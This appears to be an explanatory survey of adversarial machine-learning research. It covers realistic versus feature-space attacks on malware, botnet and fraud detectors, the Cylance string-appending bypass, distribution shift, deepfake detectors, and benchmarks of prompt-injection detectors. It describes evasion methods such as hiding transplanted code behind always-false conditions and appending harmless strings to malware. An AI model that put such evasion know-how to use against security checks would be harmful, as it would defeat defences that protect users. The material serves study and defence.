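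## Does training on small numeric changes protect against changes attackers can make?

Sometimes it does. In one set of experiments, such training fully protected botnet detectors against a realistic attack, helped text classifiers a little, and did nothing for a malware detector. How well it works depends largely on whether the changes in training resemble the ones an attacker can make to a real file, message or payment.

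### The file and its numbers

A malware scanner first converts a program into a list of numbers, such as how many system functions it imports, whether it imports a particular one (1 or 0), and how often each byte value occurs. The scanner's model then classifies this list. Feature space is the set of all such lists, and problem space is the set of real objects they describe, such as files, web pages and payments.

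An attack such as PGD changes the list. Suppose a malicious program that encrypts its victim's files imports 40 functions, including one that writes to the disk. PGD might lower the entry for that function from 1 to 0.7 and raise the total from 40 to 40.3, but no real file could have these values, because a file either imports a function or doesn't. Rounding the entry down to 0 could give a possible list, but the attacker would then have to remove the function, and the program can't work without writing to the disk.

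This problem hardly arises with digital images, because the numbers are the pixels and an attacker can set each one separately. With software, a list of numbers may match many files or none, and no formula converts the list back into a file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on an attacker who must produce a real object. The attacker can use only the available transformations, for example adding code but not deleting it. The changes must preserve the object's semantics, so malware must still do its damage. The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive preprocessing, such as the removal of code the program never runs.

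Meeting these constraints changes other numbers too. A new function call needs valid parameters and supporting code, and each of these may add entries to the list. Pierazzi and colleagues call such entries side-effect features. These features can raise or lower the model's score, and the attacker usually can't calculate their effect in advance.

Training on impossible lists can still help. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if a real object can fool the model, some list that meets the feature-space constraints can too. A model that resisted every list an attacker could produce would therefore be safe, even if its training had included many lists that match no file. But adversarial training usually covers only lists within ε of the original, and an easy edit to a file can move its list much further than ε.

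### Seven datasets in three domains

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues trained models on unrealistic attacks that take little compute, then tested them against realistic ones. For comparison, they also trained models on a realistic attack.

The text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, tweets and news items. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms, so "poorly" might become "faintly". A proofreading service filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. The label "unrealistic" is debatable, since phishers and spammers misspell words on purpose and not every system corrects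 spelling first.

The botnet detectors use statistics about network connections to find traffic from hijacked computers. PGD changes each statistic independently. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes one and then updates those that depend on it, because sending more packets, for instance, also means sending more bytes. Every FENCE example satisfied the constraints that the researchers checked, and no PGD example did.

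For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, a genetic algorithm that edits Windows program files, keeps the most promising variants and edits those again. It runs the variants in an isolated environment to check that they still work. The unrealistic attacks were PGD and a genetic algorithm called MoEvA2, which edits the list of numbers representing a file. The researchers ran MoEvA2 both with and without rules about which lists are valid.

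The table shows robust accuracy against the realistic attacks, which are TextFooler for text, FENCE for botnets and AIMED for malware. The unrealistic attacks used for training are DeepWordBug for text and PGD for botnets and malware.

| Dataset | Realistic attack in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
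| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News (AG News) | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| News (AG News) | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
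| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For botnets, PGD was also the better choice on ordinary traffic. On the Virut data, training on FENCE lowered the detector's ROC AUC from 79.96 to 71.91, while training on PGD lowered it only to 78.75. (ROC AUC measures how well a detector ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.)

For malware, training on MoEvA2 left robust accuracy slightly below the ordinary model's, at 75.75% with the validity rules and 75.35% without them. Dyrmishi and colleagues also increased the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 for malware, and for text they trained for 20 rounds instead of five, but neither model became as robust as the one trained on realistic attacks.

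The figures for realistic training may overstate the protection it gives, because most of them come from testing a model on the same attack it was trained on. PWWS is a fairer test for the text models trained on TextFooler, and the benefit of that training carried over to it. The botnet and malware experiments had no second realistic attack, so the 100% and 95.24% figures show protection only against FENCE and AIMED. The text models still misclassified more than half of the attacked inputs, whatever their training.

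### Direction and size

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these results by comparing the changes that each attack made to the same original input. They measured whether the changes pointed in the same direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They also measured the size of each change:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xₙₙ)

Here x is the original input, x̂ is the altered one, and xₙₙ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. D is the L2 distance. A value of 1 means that the altered input is as far from the original as that neighbour is.

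| Dataset | Similarity of direction | Size of unrealistic change | Size of realistic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD and AIMED) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware result fits this explanation well. PGD made tiny changes in a different direction from AIMED's, so training on them left the model unprepared for the large changes that came from editing a real file. However, a few extreme files may account for much of the average of 42.26. The published table lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. A standard deviation of 629 is impossible for a few thousand non-negative values with such a small average, so the two entries were probably swapped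 and AIMED's is 629.

Direction and size don't explain why training worked better for botnets than for text. The text attacks were similar in both, yet training on DeepWordBug helped only a little. On Neris and Virut, the realistic changes were about four times as large as the unrealistic ones, but training on PGD still gave full protection. The researchers found that TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so they reached regions the training hadn't covered. In the botnet data they examined, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent through port 443, which encrypted web traffic normally uses, so a detector that learned not to be misled by this number would resist both attacks.

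The botnet and malware experiments also differed in ways unrelated to realism. In the botnet experiment, PGD and FENCE were both gradient attacks on the same neural network. The malware model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no gradient, so the researchers created the PGD examples on a substitute neural network. This could explain part of PGD's failure, but training on examples from MoEvA2, which doesn't need gradients, failed too. The botnet models also received full adversarial training, with new attacks generated throughout, while the malware model was retrained once on a fixed set of examples. The same retraining worked with AIMED's examples, so the procedure can't be the whole problem.

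### What realistic examples cost

A defender could train on realistic attacks, but these are slow to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that generating them took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as unrealistic ones.

| Domain | Attack | Average time per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | 0.15 s | 1 |
| Text | PWWS (realistic) | 0.57 s | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler (realistic) | 0.7 s | 4.7 |
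| Botnet | PGD | 0.12 s | 1 |
| Botnet | FENCE (realistic) | 0.95 s | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.002 s | 1 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | 36 s | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED (realistic) | 45.3 s | 22,650 |

At these speeds, generating 1,500 examples takes about 19 hours with AIMED on one machine, compared with three seconds with PGD. The training set contained roughly 6,150 malicious files. Attacking each of them once with AIMED would take more than three days, and ten rounds of adversarial training with new examples each round would take about a month. Several machines could share the work, but an antivirus company's training set is likely to be much larger than this one. MoEvA2 took almost as long as AIMED and gave no protection.

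Engineering may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. PGD comes with standard software libraries, but building a realistic attack takes someone who knows the domain well enough to write down its rules, and malware experiments need an isolated environment to avoid infecting the researchers' own machines. Few domains have a realistic attack with public code, which also limited the cases the researchers could choose. Attackers have much less work to do, because they may need only one working example rather than the thousands needed for training.

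### Fraud records that could exist

Invalid examples can also distort the test. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of handling them: ignoring the rules for valid records, running the same attack but discarding invalid results afterwards, and keeping records valid throughout the search.

Their loan data show why the choice matters. A loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

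instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the amount to $11,000 but leaves the instalment alone, the two no longer match, and a simple check can reject the record. An evaluator who filters out invalid records after the search counts this as a failed attack. A constrained search instead recalculates the instalment as $365.36 after raising the amount, then continues.

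Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets and three kinds of model: a neural network, XGBoost (a widely used method based on decision trees), and an ensemble of both with logistic regression. The table shows how many valid records changed classification, averaged over three runs, when the undefended neural network was attacked with a ten-step version of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. In the last column, the attacker could change only fields that a real applicant or customer might control, so a borrower could alter the stated income but not a credit bureau's records.

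| Dataset | Share of fraud or default | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Validity rules applied during the search | Rules applied, attacker's own fields only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (Lending Club) | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Card payments (CCFD) | 0.17% | 0.0 | Not run | Not run |

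The card-payment dataset has no entries in the last two columns because its publishers had anonymised the fields, leaving no rules to apply.

On the loan data, filtering out invalid records after the attack made the model look almost immune, although an attacker who followed the rules could change thousands of decisions. Taking fields away from the attacker raised the count of successful changes that produced valid records. The attack changed about 2,830 classifications in both constrained tests, but when it could alter every field, about a quarter of the resulting records broke some other rule. For online payments, the restriction cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3, probably because the model relied mainly on fields that customers can't edit. Evaluators therefore need to check both whether a record could exist and whether the attacker could create it.

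These counts include every changed classification, so they don't estimate financial loss. A good loan that the model now rejects counts as much as a bad one that it accepts. The budget also excludes some easy changes. A fraudster can use a different type of card, but the model represents card type as a set of ones and zeros, and an attack that can change each by only 0.1 can never turn one type into another.

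How evaluators handle invalid records can also change which model they choose. When a black-box attack on online payments ignored the rules, the neural network did best of the three models and XGBoost did worst. Removing the invalid records reversed the order. Neither order shows which model would best withstand a constrained search, because Zeng and colleagues didn't run one with this attack.

Adversarial training helped the neural network against the constrained attack. Its average precision-recall score, which measures how well it ranks fraud or default above ordinary cases, rose from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments, and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated payments. The training apparently used the attack without the validity rules. As with the botnets, training on impossible records helped when the realistic attack closely resembled the one used in training.

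### One model, several distances

Even when every list of numbers is valid, robustness under one distance measure need not give robustness under another. A model that adds up weighted inputs shows this exactly. If its score for an input is s and its weights are wᵢ, the smallest changes that can bring the score to zero, where the answer changes, are:

L-infinity: |s| / Σ|wᵢ|

L2: |s| / √(Σwᵢ²)

Suppose two models each have 100 inputs and a score of 1. Model A gives one input a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, while model B gives every input a weight of 0.05.

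| Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.2 |
| L2 | 1 | 2 |
| Number of inputs, if each can change by 1 | 1 | 20 |

Model A is five times as robust as model B in L-infinity, but model B is twice as robust in L2, and an attacker has to change 20 of its inputs instead of one. Sec-SVM, a hardened version of the Android malware detector DREBIN, applies the same idea. DREBIN represents each app as a list of ones and zeros showing which components it contains, and Sec-SVM spreads the weights more evenly across that list so that an attacker has to change more entries.

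Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both detectors by copying pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. They placed each piece behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, but hard for an analysis tool to recognise as false. The copied code never runs, so the malware behaves as before. One piece of code can add many entries to the list at once, so the number of changed entries is a poor measure of the attacker's work.

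Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but the attack still got every detected malware app past both detectors, except those on which the code-editing tool crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM had similar general statistics to those that evaded the original detector. The researchers concluded that measuring distance in feature space had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness. Before any attack, Sec-SVM detected 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for the original detector.

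The researchers assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector, and they checked the altered apps only by installing and starting them on an emulator. Even so, their attack shows that an attacker can automate realistic changes on a large scale.

### Strings from a video game

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian security company Skylight Cyber found a similar failure in CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network. The product was strongly biased towards a certain video game. SC Media reported that Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. When the researchers added strings of text from the game's main program to the end of malicious files, the product usually classified the files as harmless, even though the malware itself had not changed.

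The method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, the researchers said in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. In Cylance's own tests, it worked 50% of the time. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the attack takes little effort, since even an unsophisticated attacker could add the strings without rewriting any malware.

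Skylight withheld some details to prevent abuse, but SecurityWeek reported that Skylight published before the vendor could release a fix. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed the description "universal bypass" and said the technique got past only one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. It is reasonable to distinguish a model from a product, but the researchers had found their bypass in the product itself.

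Cylance released a patch on 21 July, three days after the disclosure. It added controls to detect feature tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry later asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to check the new version. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still find some using the remaining features. It based this on experience with neural networks in other fields, and knew of no public evidence about whether the structure of files would limit attackers more than in those fields. It advised vendors to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

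A 2020 contest tested malware detectors whose designers knew they would be attacked. Apruzzese and colleagues report that each detector had to catch at least 90% of malware, wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless files, and return a result within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs, which they could alter in any way that preserved their behavior. They could submit files to the detectors and see the scores, but had no access to the models.

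The winning defence, by Quiring and colleagues, combined signatures and machine learning with a layer to counter attackers who query the detector repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware contestants submitted. Ceschin and colleagues, who won the attack phase, got all 50 of their programs past every detector, including this one. They did this mainly by embedding the malware inside another program, a known technique that needs no gradients. The 77% is an average over all the contestants' submissions, so it is a poor guide to how the defence performs against the most capable attacker.

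Transplanted code and game strings both work by adding harmless content, which suggests defending with a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature can never make a file look safer. Neither attack should work against such a classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues cite work on monotonic classifiers for Windows malware, in which the detection rate fell by 13% on average and false positives were high. They also point out that an attacker could do the reverse and insert a small piece of malicious code into a harmless app, but they leave open whether this would get past a monotonic classifier.

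## Do the inputs in use resemble the test data?

The inputs in use often differ from the test data, and this difference, called distribution shift, usually lowers both accuracy and robustness. Researchers tend to draw their training and test inputs from the same collection, while a product has to handle whatever people send it.

Let P be the distribution of test inputs and Q the distribution of inputs in use. For a model f, the robust error (the share of inputs that an attacker can make it get wrong) is:

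In the test: R_P = Pr over (x, y) from P [ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In use: R_Q = Pr over (x, y) from Q [ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The model, the attacker and the budget are the same in both lines, but the first number doesn't limit the second. Suppose a share s of the inputs in use are of a kind missing from the test, and the rest match it. Then:

R_Q = (1 − s) · R_P + s · R_new

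The test does not measure R_new, the robust error on inputs unlike the test data, so R_new could be anything from 0 to 100%. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a measured robust error of 26.29%. If a fifth of a product's inputs were new, its robust error in use could be anywhere from 21% to 41%, and if all of them were new, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Certificates have the same limitation. Each proof still holds for its own input, but the share of inputs that receive one can fall.

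### Artificial and natural changes

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to see whether training a model to resist artificial changes also prepares it for natural ones, as many researchers had hoped. The artificial conditions altered existing photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather or PGD attacks. The seven natural conditions used unaltered photographs from other sources, such as ImageNetV2, a second test set intended to replicate the original. People are about equally accurate on both ImageNet test sets, but every ordinary model did worse on ImageNetV2.

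A model that is more accurate on the original test usually also does better on the new one, so a higher score there doesn't prove that it copes better with change. Taori and colleagues therefore measured "effective robustness":

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Effective robustness is acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) is the new-test accuracy typical of ordinary models with the same acc₁. If ordinary models that score 76% on the original test usually score 64% on the new one, a model that scores 76% and 66% has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

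Effective robustness to artificial changes barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Training on far more data was the main thing that helped, but in the best case it only reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one model trained on 300 times the usual data gained nothing. Later models trained on captioned web images seemed to do much better, but *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) found that this advantage shrank once the comparison allowed for differences in training data.

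Adversarial training did help with one natural change, the small differences between neighbouring video frames. A model may label two such frames differently even though they look almost identical to a person. On two sets of these frames, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points higher than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But the training had also lowered that ordinary accuracy, and among models with the same architecture (ResNet-50), the adversarially trained ones still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below the undefended one on the two sets.

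Later results are more favourable to artificial tests. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) concludes that artificial corruptions can stand in for real-world shifts. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) finds a strong correlation on average for models that label every part of an image, though the match is close for snow and weak for brightness and fog. These findings may conflict less with the 2020 study than they seem. A generally better model is likely to score higher on both artificial and real corruptions, so raw scores correlate. Effective robustness is designed to remove the influence of general model quality.

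Taori and colleagues warned against using their results as a reason to stop studying adversarial examples, which they considered a real security problem. Their natural tests measured accuracy on photographs without adversarial changes.

### Attacks on unfamiliar photographs

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how 706 models, including 187 from RobustBench and other published work, perform when attackers alter photographs from outside the original collection. In one set of tests, they kept the attack the model had trained against but changed the photographs, using other collections of the same kinds of object or adding blur, fog and other corruptions. In the other set, they kept the original photographs and used six attacks the model had not trained against. Testing one model on all the new photographs took 79 evaluations, so they replaced AutoAttack with an attack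 that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

For CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points on new photographs and by the same amount under new attacks. For ImageNet models, it fell by 27 points on new photographs and 22 points under new attacks. The table shows robust accuracy for six training methods on CIFAR-10. The later rank is based on the average of the two middle columns.

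| Training method | Original test | New photographs | New attacks | Original rank | Later rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| AS | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 76 | 99 |
| FBF | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 | 112 |

Li and colleagues stress that the most robust models lose the most points. BDM, the original leader, loses about 30 points on average and FBF only 18, but each loses just over 40% of its original score, and BDM remains well ahead. A published ranking is therefore still useful for choosing between models, even when its percentages are far too high for the new inputs. HE and HAT are exceptions. HE did unusually well against new attacks, but the benchmark runs the same attacks on every model, and an attack adapted to HE might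 lower its score. HAT lost 46 points when the photographs contained a common kind of random noise, compared with an average of nine.

For most changes in the photographs, the new scores plotted against the old ones fell close to a straight line. By extending these lines, Li and colleagues predict that a model with 100% robust accuracy on the original test would reach only 66% on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 43% on new ImageNet ones. For ImageNet photographs with added fog, a ten-point gain on the original test corresponds to a gain of about one point. The exact predictions are uncertain because they extend the trend far beyond any existing model, and strong models departed from it most often.

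Methods designed for ordinary shifts don't solve the problem either. CARD-Deck led RobustBench's separate ranking for common corruptions and kept 83.5% accuracy on the new photographs, but its robust accuracy was 1.0% even on the original ones.

Each model in this benchmark was trained on a single collection. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues trained models on several kinds of image and found that both measured and certified robustness carried over to a kind the models hadn't seen. More varied training data may therefore help. A larger recent comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), tested 1,440 ways of adapting an existing image model, each under five conditions: unaltered images, three kinds of attack, and common corruptions. Convolutional networks, an older design, often did best. The alterations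 were all artificial, and the paper acknowledges that a gap with the real world remains.

### Deepfakes that people had to check

Deepfake detectors, which try to recognise AI-generated or AI-manipulated media, can perform much worse on real inputs than on test data. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly manipulated. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service that journalists and fact-checkers used, and others came from X posts that users had marked as suspect. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

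Seven people labelled each item as real, fake or unknown by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation, such as lips that didn't match the sound. They excluded items labelled unknown. For some audio, they also required at least two commercial detectors to classify it as fake, which probably makes commercial audio detectors look better than they are.

The researchers then ran published detectors on this material and on the test sets from the detectors' original papers. They measured AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One audio detector fell from 1.00 on its original test set to 0.43 on this material, and most of the others scored close to 0.5 on it.

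| Medium | Reported average fall in AUC | Best accuracy of a published detector after retraining | Best accuracy of a commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 48% | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 45% | 69% | 82% |

The scores of the three video detectors in the paper's results table fell by about 41% on average, so the 50% may be a mistake. The retrained detectors were trained on 60% of the new material and tested on the rest. For video and audio, they came within three points of the best commercial product, which suggests that the companies' main advantage is better training data. None of the 22 commercial detectors reached 90% accuracy, the level that Chandra and colleagues estimate for trained human analysts. The best image product was right 99% of the time when it called something fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

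These items were probably harder than typical online media, because people often submitted what they couldn't judge for themselves. They are therefore a good sample of what a fact-checking service receives, but not of social media as a whole. The commercial results are for products as they were in December 2024.

### Malware detectors that trained on the future

A badly designed test can hide a shift in its own data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that this was common in research on Android malware, where published F1 scores of up to 0.99 made malware detection look almost solved. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware, with recall, the share of malware the detector catches, and a perfect score is 1.

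Their first objection, which they call spatial bias, concerns the mix of malware and harmless apps. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps. If half of the test apps are malware, its F1 is 0.97. If only 1% of the apps in use are malware, 10,000 apps will include 100 malicious ones. The same detector catches 95 of them but also flags 99 harmless apps, so its F1 drops to 0.65.

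The second objection is temporal bias. If researchers split several years of apps at random, the detector may train on malware from one year and be tested on malware from an earlier one. It may then have seen close relatives of the test apps that nobody could have collected when those test apps appeared. In a fair test, every training app is older than every test app.

Pendlebury and colleagues built a test framework that enforces both conditions and used it to re-evaluate three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. They concluded that the two biases commonly inflate results. The framework also shows how performance changes as the test apps get newer, so a buyer could ask how well a detector is likely to work over the next three months instead of relying on one average. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even detectors retrained to counter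 ageing may not perform consistently over time.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

For prompt-injection detectors, a shift in ordinary text can be as serious as a new attack, because the detector may start blocking legitimate work. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test called NotInject to measure this. Its designers compared known injections with ordinary requests, picked out words much more common in the injections, and had language models write harmless sentences containing them. A question like "Can I ignore this warning when I install the program?" is harmless but contains "ignore", a word typical of attacks. NotInject has 113 sentences each with one, two and three such trigger words.

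*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false-positive rates on this test. Granite's rate rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.54%, and WildGuard's from 0.88% to 2.65%. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, and ShieldGemma had no false positives. Each group has 113 sentences, so 10.62% is only twelve false positives, and small differences between models mean little.

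Sentences written for a test may also be easier than real ones. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) took harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its usual test data wrongly flagged about a third of them. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but not on those from public sources. None of the three detectors that the researchers trained themselves achieved both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less at any threshold. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the one-third figure is not an estimate of how often a product would block its users.

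Detectors inside an agent read another kind of input, the records, lists and confirmations that tools return. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. No attacker was present, so every flag was a false alarm. One detector, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated." as an injection with complete confidence.

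The table shows five of the fifteen detectors. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's tool outputs. For the last three columns, Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is an older benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged (AgentDojo) | Tasks blocked (AgentDojo) | Injections caught (AgentDojo) | Injections caught (τ-bench) | Injections caught (BIPIA) |
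|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard. On AgentDojo, PIGuard falsely blocks more than half of the tasks at its normal threshold, and at a stricter threshold it catches almost no injections. The false alarms help explain why the agent that Nasr and colleagues protected with PIGuard completed so few ordinary tasks.

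Liu found an explanation in the training data. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so that benchmark tested it on familiar material. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When these instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of them, compared with 55.8% of the instructions that were not in its training data. Horizon-Labs had not trained on data from any of the benchmarks, but it had trained on agent-style text. The format of the training inputs apparently mattered more than whether they included a particular attack.

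The detectors' false-alarm rates were more consistent across benchmarks than their detection rates. A detector that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, so testing it on one agent's ordinary traffic gives some idea of how much it would disrupt another. A detector's rank by injections caught on one set of agent tasks only weakly predicted its rank on the other, and its rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo at all. Liu used only a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapts would probably get more injections past every detector in the table.

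### When attackers cause the shift

Inputs also change for reasons unrelated to a defence, such as when phone cameras improve, companies redesign their logos, or developers connect agents to new tools. Attackers, however, change their inputs because the defence is working. The distribution Q then depends on the model, and improving the model changes Q again.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks that use trick A and 20% of those that use trick B. If nine in ten attackers use A, it catches 83% of attacks. If attackers notice and nine in ten switch to B, it catches 27%, although it is just as good at recognising each trick as before. Retraining it to catch B would give attackers a reason to look for trick C. Retraining it to recognise a redesigned logo wouldn't prompt another redesign, because the logo's owner isn't trying to avoid the detector.

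Most of the evidence on shifts mixes ordinary drift with deliberate evasion. Newer Android malware differs from older malware partly because the operating system has changed and partly because malware writers want to avoid detection. In the deepfake data, retrained audio detectors were 18 points less accurate on clips with background music. The music could be a disguise or a common way to make a clip more appealing. Apruzzese and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in their phishing logs. Among the pages the detector was unsure about, they found far more ordinary drift than evasion.

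Attackers usually have no reason to alter harmless traffic, so it can help an operator tell ordinary drift from a change in attacks. If false alarms increase, ordinary drift is the likely cause. If the detector misses more attacks soon after an update while harmless inputs look the same as before, attackers have probably responded to the update.

How hard a shift is to repair depends on its cause. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough, without any attacker. When the mix of requests changed, accuracy on the requests the system answered fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers to similar-looking inputs changed, reweighting couldn't help, and the system needed freshly labelled examples. An attacker who makes a malicious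 page look like a harmless one causes this harder kind of shift. Monitoring detected a small shift of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. An attacker who changes tactics after every update could therefore do much of their damage before the operator has enough new examples to recalibrate the defence.

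## What does a defence cost in accuracy, delay and false alarms?

Adversarial training lowers an image model's ordinary accuracy by several percentage points, diffusion purification usually takes seconds per image, and when attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false. Some recent safeguards for language models have much smaller drawbacks. Whether a product should have a defence depends on these drawbacks, how often attackers target it, and how much harm one attacker can do.

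### Ordinary accuracy

The measured loss of accuracy depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. Bunzel compared robust models with the best undefended model on record for each dataset, and also with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives averages over all the robust models in each group. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 kinds of object.

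| Test and budget | Robust models | Ordinary accuracy | Points below the best undefended model | Points below a similar undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity of 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity of 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |

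The last column is closer to the accuracy lost to the defence itself, because the best undefended models often have a stronger architecture or more training data. On ImageNet, the robust models misclassify about 27% of ordinary photographs and similar undefended models about 18%, so the defence increases errors by nearly half. The 17.47-point loss for CIFAR-100 is probably an overestimate, because Bunzel had to estimate some of the undefended scores from related architectures. With exact matches only, the loss is 13.96 points. The ImageNet comparison uses only exact matches, but its undefended models follow their original training recipes, and newer recipes would widen the gap.

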